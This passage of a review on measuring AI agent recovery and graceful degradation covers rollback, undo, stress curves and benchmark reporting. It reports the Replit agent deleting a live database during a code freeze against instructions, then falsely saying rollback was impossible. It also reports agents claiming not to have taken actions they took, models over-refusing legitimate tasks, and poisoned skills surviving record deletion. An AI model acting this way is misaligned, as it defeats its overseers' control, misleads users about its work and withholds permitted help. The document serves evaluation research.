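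The histories were artificial and came from a different model, so the rates may not apply to an agent that resumes its own work. The resumed condition also changed several things at once: the request was in the past, the facts were already there, and the harmful action was ready to run. Even so, GLM-5.3's 20% rate after direct requests would make it look to an operator much safer than it is when it resumes such work.

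The same study shows why an absence of harm doesn't establish recovery. When the researchers cut the inherited history short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm in 60 runs. But 22 of those runs timed out, the other 38 ended without resolving the task, and the model didn't use the safe tool in any of them. Wu and colleagues therefore record safe completions separately from refusals, failed attempts and timeouts. They also recommend that a resuming agent obtain fresh authorisation before it takes any action left over from the earlier work.

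### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling the agent back to a point before the harmful plan removes the plan from its history, but may leave other parts of the system's state unchanged. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a partial rollback can invalidate an earlier safety check, because the check may have depended on a combination of states that no longer exists. The harness should therefore repeat safety checks after a rollback instead of relying on a saved result.

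A rollback can also cause new effects in the outside world. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a restored agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already made, and the server may treat that version as a new request. If the harness computes a payment's identifier from the wording of the request, the second version gets a new identifier and the bank won't recognise it as a duplicate.

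The final state doesn't always reveal such duplicates, so UndoBench also checks the history of external effects. When the harness simply repeated calls whose confirmation had been lost, the two small Llama models produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials. Duplicates occurred in all 400 trials on the five workflows where nothing on the server prevented them.

### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an action means returning whatever it changed to its previous state, whereas compensating for it means taking a further action to make up for the first, which still happened. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for a true undo: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state.

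Few payments meet these requirements once the money has moved. In the invoice example, the supplier compensated for the duplicate payment by returning it. The accounts still contain both transfers, though, and the company was short of the money in the meantime. The other $4,000 went to a thief who does not intend to return it. The agent used the same tool in both cases, so an operator can't tell from a label on the tool whether compensation will work. Unrecoverable losses belong in the tail loss.

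Researchers disagree about whether an agent can reverse the effects of a sent message. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), an agent can compensate for a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Which view is more useful depends on the harm. A quick correction can repair most of the damage from a wrong delivery date, but no later message can make a stranger forget a patient's diagnosis. Restoring a backup doesn't help with leaked data either, because the company never lost its own copy.

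Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that compensation, like the original action, needs its own permissions and can have an uncertain outcome. If the request to return a duplicate payment times out, the agent doesn't know whether the request went through, just as it didn't know after the first timeout.

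Restoring an earlier state exactly can erase work that other people have done since. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it, and the harness then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its exact original state, but also deleted a row that had been added later. Comparing the final data with the starting data would have passed both failed repairs. The right comparison is with the state that would exist if the agent had never made the error and everyone else had done the same work.

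Waghmare and Sufi also drew up a register of 536 tools and classed 115 of them as irreversible in their broadest use. Such a register is a good starting point for deciding which actions need approval, but its labels are uncertain. One of the authors reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, agreed with 75 of the draft labels and judged 67 tools harder to reverse than the register did. Tests of actual reversals are also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

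### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

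The agent told Lemkin that rollback would not work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. But the rollback worked, and Lemkin recovered the data. The correct answer was already in Replit's documentation, which, as quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback includes "any database changes".

The agent had done serious damage, as it said, but it was wrong that the damage was permanent. A false claim like this can cause a loss if the user gives up on recoverable data or overwrites it while rebuilding. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, the agent's account needed challenging. An evaluator should test such claims by attempting the restoration, whether the agent reports that it is impossible or that it is complete. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data (SFist, 2025), so evaluators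 should check a restored database for invented records as well as missing ones.

Recovering the data did not restore the protection that had failed. Replit announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation may well do more than a freeze, because it can keep an agent away from live data even if the agent ignores its instructions. But in a later review of Replit's changes, SaaStr wrote that controls which agents can't bypass remained "a large issue". On that account, the freeze still depended partly on the agent obeying it.

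### Checks after apparent recovery

An episode can meet the refund operator's definition of recovery without the system being safe again. To establish that it is safe, the operator needs further checks:

| Check | In the refund test |
|---|---|
| Confirm the task from independent records | Compare the refund with the bank's ledger, not the agent's report |
| List every external effect, including those of retries | Look for duplicate refunds, messages to customers and new permissions |
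| Compare the data with what they would be without the error | Make sure that the repair kept other staff's later changes |
| Test each protection by every available route | Submit a false account number through both the main and the backup payment tool |
| Compare the agent's statements with the evidence | Check any claim that it restored a record or could not restore it |
| Wait for delayed effects, then look again | Recheck after the longest time a pending refund can take |
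| Return to normal work, then retest | Process more requests from the same customers |

Waiting matters because, as Zhu and colleagues warn, a query can correctly report no payment just before a delayed request goes through. If the agent pays again because of that result, it creates the duplicate payment it was trying to avoid.

The retest has to come after the agent resumes work, especially if it stores memories or writes instructions for its own later use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents turned records of poisoned work into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80.0% of the attacks through those skills still worked. A test that checked only whether the records were gone would have missed these attacks.

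Chen and colleagues propose letting the agent continue for a preset number of updates and then repeating the same safety tests. Evaluators should also state how long they let it continue and which copies or outside systems they could not inspect. The rarer the problem, the longer the agent needs to continue. By the formula for rare events, an evaluator needs 59 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a leftover error that affects a random 5% of requests.

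The original refund test can't include such a retest, because it starts every episode with a fresh database. Resetting the database favours agent A, which left the false account number in ten customers' records. If the operator kept the database and those customers later requested another refund, A could send all ten payments to the thief, as many as B sent.

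## Measuring how performance declines as stress grows

The refund operator still has to check one limit, that at least 60% of refunds are correct when one tool call in five fails. Testing only at that fault rate would not show how the agent performs when more calls fail. A stress curve shows this by plotting performance at several levels of severity.

To build a performance curve, the operator chooses a severity scale, here the share of tool calls that fail, and gives each agent the same 1,000 attack-free requests at every level. Harm needs a separate curve because an agent can fail a task with or without causing harm. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports separate results for task success, compute use, and effects on security and alignment in a model with two bits flipped in one of its weights.

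| Tool calls that fail | A: correct refunds | B: correct refunds | A: wrong payments per 1,000 | B: wrong payments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 70% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 10 | 0 |

When A can't look up a customer's account, it sometimes uses an outdated number from an email. B's harness suspends the payment tool when more than a third of its calls fail, and hands every request to a clerk.

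Both agents average 70% correct refunds over the five levels, but that average applies to a company that faces each level equally often. If the tools worked perfectly on nine days in ten and failed 40% of the time on the tenth, A would average 86% and B 81%. If they failed 30% of the time on the tenth day instead, A would average 87% and B 89%.

### Slope, collapse point and floor

The slope between two neighbouring levels is the change in success, *S*, divided by the change in severity, λ:

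$$\text{slope}_j = \frac{S(\lambda_{j+1}) - S(\lambda_j)}{\lambda_{j+1} - \lambda_j}$$

Agent A loses one point of success for each extra percentage point of failed calls throughout the tested range. Agent B's slopes between successive tested levels are 0, 0, −1 and −8. The collapse point is the lowest tested severity at which success has fallen by more than a stated threshold since the previous level. With a threshold of 30 points, B collapses at 40% and A does not collapse at any tested level. B's actual collapse begins somewhere between 30% and 40%, and the operator can narrow this range by testing 35%, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the drop.

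An operator with a minimum acceptable success rate, or floor, θ needs the highest severity up to which the agent stays at or above it:

$$\lambda_\theta = \max\{\lambda_j : S(\lambda_i) \ge \theta \text{ for all } i \le j\}$$

A stays at or above a 75% floor until 10% of calls fail, and B does so until 30% fail. With a 50% floor, A lasts until 40% and B until 30%. But A is exactly on the 50% floor at that point, and 1,000 requests leave an uncertainty of about ±3 points, so stress levels that put an agent near the floor warrant extra runs. Both agents meet the operator's limit at a 20% failure rate, where B is 20 points ahead. An operator who tested only 0% and 20% would see no decline in B.

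Beal (2012), in *How resilient is it anyway?*, measures graceful degradation by dividing the width of the degraded zone by the width of the acceptable zone before it. Suppose that at least 75% correct is acceptable and below 50% is failure. If straight lines connect the results at the tested stress levels, A is acceptable up to 15% stress and degraded from 15% to 40%, so its ratio is 25/15, or about 1.7. B's ratio is about 0.1 because it goes from acceptable to failing within about 3 percentage points of stress.

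Changing the units of the severity scale doesn't affect this ratio, but a nonlinear change does. If a refund takes five tool calls, 56% of refunds meet at least one fault when the fault rate per call is 15%, and 92% do when it is 40%. If severity is measured as the share of refunds that meet a fault, A's ratio falls to 0.7, though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Beal doesn't regard this as a defect, provided that the scale is the quantity people intend to regulate. The refund company can monitor its fault rate per call, so that rate is the sensible scale here.

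An agent can keep its success rate steady as stress grows by using more retries, then collapse when they run out. Woods calls this decompensation. The success curve may not show that a collapse is near, but plotting the share of the call budget that the agent uses at each stress level would.

### A curve from simulated faults

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, produced such a curve for five methods of organising an agent's tool calls. They ran 100 tasks at six fault intensities, from 0 to 0.5 per tool step, with three random seeds each. They simulated the tools and decisions, without a live language model. Their own method, self-healing, diagnoses the type of failure and chooses a matching repair. The table shows four of the five methods.

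| Method | Success at intensities 0 to 0.3 | Success at 0.4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no recovery | 80.4% | 49.3% |
| Retry | 98.4% | 86.7% |
| Start again with a new plan | 98.2% | 85.2% |
| Self-healing | 99.6% | 97.3% |

Self-healing beats plain retrying by 1.2 points in the lower stress range and by 10.6 points in the upper range, so a test under only mild stress would have made the choice between them look unimportant.

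The fixed workflow failed whenever a fault occurred, so its failure rate indicates how many runs met one, about 20% at low intensities and 51% at high ones. If the other methods met faults about equally often, retrying saved about 92% of affected runs at low intensities but 74% at high ones, probably because the retry itself was more likely to fail. The curve also depends on the retry limit. At an intensity of 0.4 with a single recovery attempt, retrying reached 79.0% and self-healing 90.3%.

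The fault intensity an evaluator sets can differ from what an agent actually encounters. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition encountered no fault, 17 of them because the agent never called a tool. Excluding all 55 increased the measured drop in task score from 60% to 67%. Evaluators should plot, or at least report, the faults that actually reached the agent.

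### ReliabilityBench's surface

Real users also rephrase their requests, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore measures a surface over three variables:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \text{mean over tasks of } \Pr(\text{all } k \text{ runs succeed} \mid \varepsilon, \lambda)$$

Here *k* is the number of repetitions, ε is how strongly the request is altered, and λ is the intensity of tool faults. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time. As with repeated attacks, the chance of succeeding every time falls less with repetition if the failures are concentrated in the same tasks.

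At ε = 0.1, the benchmark replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders conditions. At ε = 0.2, it adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong through timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed formats or stale data. Ordinary code checks the final state, for example whether a flight reservation exists in the right name.

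Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures. Every combination ran twice, at three levels of ε and two of λ.

| | Unaltered requests | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 88.8% |
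| ReAct (Gemini) | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Reflexion (Gemini) | 96.3% | 86.3% |

Gemini's success rate fell to 84.0% with both altered requests and faults. The main reason to measure a surface is to see whether two stresses make each other worse, which separate curves can't show.

In travel tasks without faults, ReAct succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and in both runs of a pair 75.0% of the time. Since 12.5% of runs failed and 25% of pairs contained a failure, no pair contained two failures. The same is true of customer support and online shopping. The agent could evidently do these tasks, but not reliably, which a single run of each would not have shown.

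The evidence on faults is much weaker. Gupta defines a critical threshold, the point at which the surface drops below an acceptable level, but the experiments test only two values of λ. Two values give only one slope and can't show where performance suddenly collapses. Agent B, for example, would score 90% at both. The benchmark also defines λ = 0.3, but the experiments leave it out.

The published slopes are also hard to interpret. Success reportedly fell by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion between λ = 0 and 0.2, or 3.75 and 5 points per 0.1. The paper gives the slopes as −0.38 and −0.50 "per 0.1 λ", but these values match the change per whole unit of λ, with success written as a fraction. Both falls exactly equal those from altered requests in the table, so they may not measure the effect of faults at all. In a separate experiment at λ = 0.2, the agents completed 96.25% of tasks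 with mixed faults, only slightly below the 96.9% for unaltered requests overall.

In that experiment, agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone, a difference of four episodes out of 80. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The conclusion that simpler designs cope better with faults may be right, but it needs a larger test.

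Gupta also summarizes the surface by its volume, which is 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. Because the volume is a kind of average, it can hide a collapse, just as the 70% that A and B share can.

### Operating margin and stress capacity

An agent can keep its success rate up while its costs or safety violations grow. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the household-robot study, combines these in a single curve. At each severity from 0 to 1, it calculates five ratios, for task progress, completed subgoals, recovery cost, stability of behaviour and safety violations. Each ratio equals 1 when the agent just meets the relevant limit and is higher when it does better. The study calculates them from poor results rather than average ones, such as a low quantile of progress and a high quantile of cost. The operating margin is the mean of the *K* lowest ratios, minus 1:

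$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{(j)}(\lambda) - 1$$

Stress capacity is the highest severity at which the margin is still at least zero:

$$\lambda^* = \sup\{\lambda \in [0,1] : M(\lambda) \ge 0\}$$

Suppose an agent's safety ratio is 0.7 and its other ratios are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. With *K* = 2, the margin is −0.1 and the agent is past its capacity. With *K* = 3, the margin is 0 and the agent passes even though it breaks its safety limit. The evaluator should use only the lowest ratio when safety is a firm requirement. The definition of λ* has another flaw. An agent whose margin is negative at 0.4 and positive at 0.6 would get a capacity of at least 0.6. Requiring the agent to pass at every lower level too would fix this.

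Stress capacity can distinguish methods with similar success rates. SMART-LLM and CoPAL completed 55.7% and 55.8% of their tasks, but their stress capacities were 0.40 and 0.85. But stress capacity alone is a poor guide to quality. CycleVLA had a capacity of 0.72 and completed only 22.2% of its tasks, so the study's limits must be loose enough to allow frequent failure.

Both measures capture only graceful degradation, although the study presents them as graceful extensibility. The researchers chose the kinds of stress and the scale in advance, whereas Woods treats a surprise as an event outside people's model of the system, not merely a rare or severe one. Raising λ from 0.8 to 1 gives the agent more of a stress the testers already understand. The measures also don't record whether the agent brought in new resources or changed its priorities.

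The study's attempt to improve extensibility has the same limitation. The researchers had seen agents stall under high stress, repeatedly waiting or receiving the same feedback, so they added a monitor that detects stalls and prompts the agent to take a productive action or end the task. Completion rose from 83.3% to 91.7%, while recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. The trade may be worthwhile, but the monitor made the agent more robust to a known failure, not more extensible.

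Evaluators could still use stress capacity as the starting point for a test of extensibility. After finding an agent's limit, they can push the agent past it with an unfamiliar disturbance in two separate runs. In the first, the agent has only its usual tools. In the second, it can also consult a person, use a second payment route and postpone less urgent work. The difference in how much work the agent completes safely would show how well it uses the extra options.

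### Lasting disruption in a commons game

Stress can also persist or return, which gives a group the chance to change how it works. *Multidimensional approach to complex system resilience analysis* adds stress as a dimension to models of performance over time and displays the results as a heat map. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* also varies stress and tracks performance over time, comparing groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game about a shared resource.

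The players pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain, and a tree disappears for good if someone takes its last apple. A bot that harvests unsustainably plays in every episode, which makes it a lasting disruption. Each episode also has one to three shocks, each of which removes apples with a probability of 30, 50 or 70%. These combinations make nine scenarios, which every group played from easiest to hardest. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons in memory. Only some groups could communicate.

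The score compares four indicators with a baseline: apples, surviving trees, equality of consumption, and how regularly each player gets food. If $t_d$ is the time before the disruption, $\Delta t_f$ the time from there to the worst point, and $\Delta t_r$ the time from the worst point to the end, the score for one indicator is

$$\rho = \frac{t_d + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

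*F* is performance relative to the baseline during the decline, and *G* is the same measure during the recovery. The paper writes both as integrals over time, but the formula gives 1 for undisturbed performance only if they are averages. A harmonic mean combines the four indicators, so one very low score pulls the combined score down sharply.

In a game of 250 steps with a shock at step 50 and the worst point at step 100, an *F* of 0.8 and a *G* of 0.6 give a score of (50 + 40 + 90) / 250 = 0.72. If the shock came at step 150 instead, with the same *F* and *G* and the worst point again 50 steps later, the score would be 0.88, because the group spent longer undisturbed. Comparisons are therefore fair only when the shocks come at the same times.

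The human groups kept high scores throughout, with or without communication. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply as the shocks grew when the groups couldn't communicate, but when they could, their scores held up in several intermediate scenarios and dropped mainly when shocks were both frequent and severe. The researchers then ran 1,000-step games with slower regrowth, but only with people, because the GPT-4 groups had typically used up the apples before step 250. In these longer games, the human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in every scenario.

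This is a better attempt to measure adaptation than a single disturbed run, because the players could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. In the long games without communication, the human groups scored lower in one mild scenario and higher again in harsher ones, which suggests that they learned. But the scenarios became harder as the players gained experience, so the scores reflect both. Repeating the same scenario, or clearing the agents' memories between scenarios, would help separate learning from endurance.

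A sensible adaptation can even lower the score. Equality fell slightly when players could communicate, and the researchers suspect this was because groups kept the bot away from the apples. The comparison is also weak evidence about current models, since GPT-4 is old and received the game as text descriptions, while the human players saw it on a screen.

### Scoring degraded behaviour

When the refund tools fail too often, the best an agent can do may be to ask a question, pause, hand over the request or offer a reduced service. At a 40% fault rate, B hands over all its requests. If handovers count as failures, B scores 0% and A scores 50%, even though only A sends money to the wrong accounts. If handovers count as successes, B scores 100%, but so would an agent that handed over every request when the tools were working normally.

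*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites earlier audits that found two scoring errors in existing benchmarks. Graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. On τ-bench, an agent that returns only empty responses scores 38%. The paper proposes counting a pause as competent if the agent holds off on the next action, names what is missing, and then asks for the information, makes one limited check or hands over the task.

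*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents pause only when a pause is justified, using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one version but not in the other, because of a problem such as missing information, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

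In the versions where the agent should not act, it stopped and told the user in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In another 2.6% it took the action and then claimed it hadn't, which is worse than an open failure because the user has no reason to check. In the remaining 17.8% it stopped without telling the user. Liu and colleagues count these silent stops as failures, since the user has nothing to act on, but they also recalculated the results giving silent stops half credit and full credit. Half credit barely changed the ranking, but full credit raised the score of Kimi K2.5, which stopped silently most often, from 33.5% to 57.6% and moved Claude Opus 4.7 from second place to fifth.

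More caution doesn't always improve performance. With strict instructions to stop if anything was unclear, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, but Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it refused far more of the tasks it should have done. *DUET* (2026), which trains agents to solve and grade spreadsheet tasks, guards against such unnecessary refusals. Under its grading rules, a clarifying question earns credit only if the request is truly ambiguous, and leaving the file unedited when the intent was clear is a serious failure.

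Evaluators should give partial credit for reduced service, because an agent can complete a task but do it much worse than usual. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, task scores fell by 57% even among runs that completed both with and without faults. Evaluators should also draw separate curves for the most important work. An agent that processes only urgent refunds during an outage degrades more gracefully than one that processes the same number of refunds chosen at random.

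The refund operator can score handovers by their cost, which is $20 each:

| Tool calls that fail | A: mean cost per request | B: mean cost per request | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $4.00 | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| 20% | $10.98 | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| 30% | $27.92 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| 40% | $59.80 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

This doesn't reward inaction on a normal day or add a penalty for it in a crisis. SEBoK describes graceful degradation as the ability to move to desirable states when damaged, so B's sudden stop could count as graceful. However, the clerks couldn't keep up with every request for long, so the company would need extra staff or a queue that puts urgent refunds first. A's success rate declines more smoothly, but A becomes more expensive than having no agent when somewhere between 20% and 30% of calls fail, and the operator should switch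 it off before then.

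## Reporting the results and auditing published benchmarks

The refund operator now has about a dozen figures for each agent, and a selective report could favour either one. The agents tie on the average drop, B does better when both restart from hard saved errors, and A does far better on wrong payments. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand which quantities to report, and then publish all of them.

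### A minimum report

| Quantity | Figure to publish | What has to accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | Share of undisturbed episodes completed correctly | Number of different tasks, and of repeats |
| Average drop | Points lost on the same tasks under disturbance | How many episodes turned from success to failure, and the reverse |
| Tail loss | Mean loss over a stated worst fraction | Cost of each outcome; attempts per scenario; whether the attacker adapts |
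| Recovery rate | Share of off-course episodes that returned | Share that went off course, and share never corrected |
| Time and cost | Share recovered by each minute, step or model call | When timing starts and stops; every run, recovered or not |
| Safety after recovery | Share of recovered episodes with all protections working and no leftover effects | Routes tested, and the wait before the retest |
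| Stress curve | Success and harm at several severities | Faults that actually reached the agent |

The time row includes a share of runs because some runs have no recovery time to average. For example, Bholani calls the recovery time "effectively infinite" when a fixed workflow silently drops a step and continues.

The claim that an agent is safe after recovery needs the most evidence. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, but evidence of recovery has to cover every place where the same influence could become active again.

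Every reported result also needs a range, and the number of runs is a poor guide to its width. In UndoBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 1,162 of 1,440 clean runs, or 80.69%. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 79 to 83%. Sah and colleagues resampled whole workflows instead of single runs and got 57 to 99%. The 1,440 runs repeat only 12 workflows, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a new workflow. An evaluator who can do more runs should usually use them on new tasks.

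Missing outcomes need their own range, separate from the confidence interval. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026; not Aayush Gupta, who built ReliabilityBench) tested whether recovery advice helps agents that work in GitLab, a platform for software projects. In one comparison, 161 of 192 planned runs with guidance ended in the correct state, against 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. One run with guidance had an unknown outcome. The gain is 9.90 points if that run is counted as a failure and 10.42 if it is counted as a success. This is a good way to treat missing data, but readers could easily mistake the range for a confidence interval. Chance alone would add about 8 points either way if the runs were independent, and more if results cluster by task, since the study used only six related tasks.

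The report should also state what the harness does by default when a tool fails. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times, while OpenAI's framework turns the error into a message for the model. The same model could have different recovery rates under the two frameworks. The paper also cites drops in success "of up to 50 points" from AgentChaos, a benchmark that injects faults between the agent and its model provider. The 50-point figure is a maximum over many conditions, which is useful as a warning but can't replace the average.

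Publishing the full record of every episode takes little effort and lets other people calculate measures the evaluators left out. Sah and colleagues used their own logs this way to reconstruct the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once, a measure their software had failed to save.

Calculating recovery from logs, however, requires a definition of recovery. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work by typing commands, uses written instructions for labelling saved runs. A recovery counts only if a later action resolves the failure or clearly moves the task past it, which includes workarounds but excludes unrelated commands that happen to work. The refund agent that switched to an older payment tool that lacks account checks would probably qualify, so evaluators need to label any loss of safeguards separately.

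### What published benchmarks cover

The next table compares six benchmarks with the minimum report. "Yes" means the published results include the quantity, and "part" means they include a narrower or related figure. "Logs" means step-by-step records of the runs would be enough to calculate it, if the researchers release them and, for tail loss, someone assigns a loss to each outcome. "No" means obtaining it would take new runs or new checks.

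| Benchmark | Clean success | Average drop | Tail loss | Recovery rate | Time or cost | Safety after recovery | Stress curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Yes | Yes | Logs | Logs | Logs | No | No |
| *Recovery-Bench* | Yes | Part | No | Part | Logs | No | No |
| UndoBench | Yes | Yes | Logs | Yes | Part | Part | No |
| ReliabilityBench | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | Part |
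| *The Detour Is the Danger* | Part | Part | Logs | Part | Logs | Yes | Part |
| *AgentRoboCritic* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the six reports a tail loss. AgentDojo comes closest because it records whether each attack succeeded, but it counts a leaked calendar entry the same as a stolen payment. The system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI state how many attempts the attacker had, which most benchmarks don't, but they also report success rates, not losses.

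Recovery-Bench has a partial entry for the drop because its clean and recovery scores cover different sets of tasks. Its entry for the recovery rate is also partial because Letta doesn't check whether a model repaired the inherited errors or worked around them.

UndoBench's paired runs give it the best-defined recovery rate of the six, but none of the recovery methods that Sah and colleagues compared could undo anything. The comparison left out checkpoint restoration and compensating actions, and EvoUndo, the method built for undoing, ran without any reversing functions and fell back on retrying. The main results table reports five measures, but the recovery rate and the exactly-once rate are identical throughout, as are the rates of duplicate effects and unsafe retries. The benchmark checks for duplicate and missing effects but not for lost protections, so its entry for safety is partial.

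ReliabilityBench has a partial entry for clean success because its headline baseline isn't fully clean. Gupta reports 96.88% success on unaltered requests, or 155 of 160 episodes. The design produces 160 such episodes per model only if runs with tool faults are included, so half of the baseline episodes had faults switched on. ReliabilityBench is one of the few benchmarks that report how much extra work faults cause. ReAct made 1.2 extra tool calls per fault and Reflexion made 1.8. If those averages include faults that the agents never recovered from, ReAct made 1.5 extra calls per recovery and Reflexion made 2.7, a wider gap than in the published figures.

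*The Detour Is the Danger* is the only one of the six with a full entry for safety after recovery. Ma and colleagues designed their experiments to study this, so most of their other figures describe lost protections rather than failed tasks. They varied how many times in a row the protective step failed, but only up to three, so their stress curve is partial.

*AgentRoboCritic* reports recovery time as the minimum report specifies, giving the share of failed actions that the agent had recovered from within a given number of later actions. The denominator includes the failures it never recovered from. RoboDojo, one of the 12 benchmarks, contributes 9,923 of the 12,163 failed actions, so the pooled figure mostly describes that benchmark, although the paper also lists each benchmark separately. These rates aren't comparable with UndoBench's because they count a recovery even if the episode later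 fails.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. For example, *ContinuityBench* already runs an uninterrupted baseline for its tasks, so it could report how often an agent that completes a task without interruption also completes it when interrupted. Measuring safety after recovery is harder, because evaluators have to decide in advance which protections each task requires and then test them again at the end.

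### "Multi-step task resilience"

The name of this measure, which the compendium *Defining AI Agents* credits to AlShikh and colleagues (2025), suggests that it would cover several of these columns at once. But because it divides recoveries by all multi-step tasks, it mixes two of them. If *d* is the share of tasks that go off course and *r* the recovery rate among those, then

$$\text{MTR} = \frac{\text{tasks with a recovery}}{\text{all multi-step tasks}} = d \times r$$

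In the refund test, A scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% and B scores 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. A looks three times as resilient, mostly because it entered more false account numbers. If A made half as many errors and still corrected 90% of them, its score would fall to 4.5%.

A reader can't work out *d* or *r* from the score alone. A score of 9% could come from an agent that goes wrong in 9% of tasks and always recovers, or from one that goes wrong in every task and recovers in 9% of them. An evaluator who has examined the runs closely enough to find the recoveries can usually find the failures to recover in the same pass, and should publish *d* and *r* separately.

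The compendium's "worst-case success" is the share of tasks that an agent completes under every disturbance tested. Suppose an agent completes 90% of runs across ten disturbances. If the failures are all in the same tenth of the tasks, its worst-case success is 90%, but if each task fails under exactly one disturbance, it is zero. The measure helps show whether failures are concentrated in the same tasks, but it counts a harmless failure the same as a theft, so it can't replace a measure of tail loss.

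### A survey of 435 works

*Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents with lasting memory, gives a broader picture of how rarely researchers measure recovery. It started from 97 works and added the rest in fifteen rounds of searching, many of which targeted rollback, permissions and deletion. The search covered January 2023 to June 2026, plus some older foundational works. The survey recorded each work's type and subject area, which of ten stages in the life of stored information it dealt with, and which of six properties it addressed, such as who may use the information and whether anyone can restore it. A work could count towards several stages. Retrieving information appeared in 269 works, writing it in 200 and rolling it back in 27.

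The researchers found no work among the 435 that reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it requires. They also found no figures for recovery-time or recovery-point objectives, so none of these works had measured how much state is lost during recovery.

The count of 27 is approximate. A second person coded 236 of the works without seeing the original labels. At least one coder assigned the rollback label to 19 of these, but both assigned it to only 11. Even if the true count were three times as high, rollback would appear in 81 works, or 19% of the collection, compared with 62% for retrieval. The searches favoured rollback, so it might well be less common in the field as a whole, though they may have missed work that uses different vocabulary. The 27 works cover three abilities that differ greatly in difficulty: reverting a stored fact, compensating for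 a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. According to the survey, the last of these is the rarest.

The survey's finding that no work measures recovery is less well supported than the count. The survey itself cites Or's MTTR-A, which measures recovery time, as a start. Recovery-Bench had also reported agents' success from corrupted starting points in August 2025, and UndoBench and *The Detour Is the Danger* appeared after the survey's search ended. The finding holds best for work on agents' stored memory up to mid-2026.

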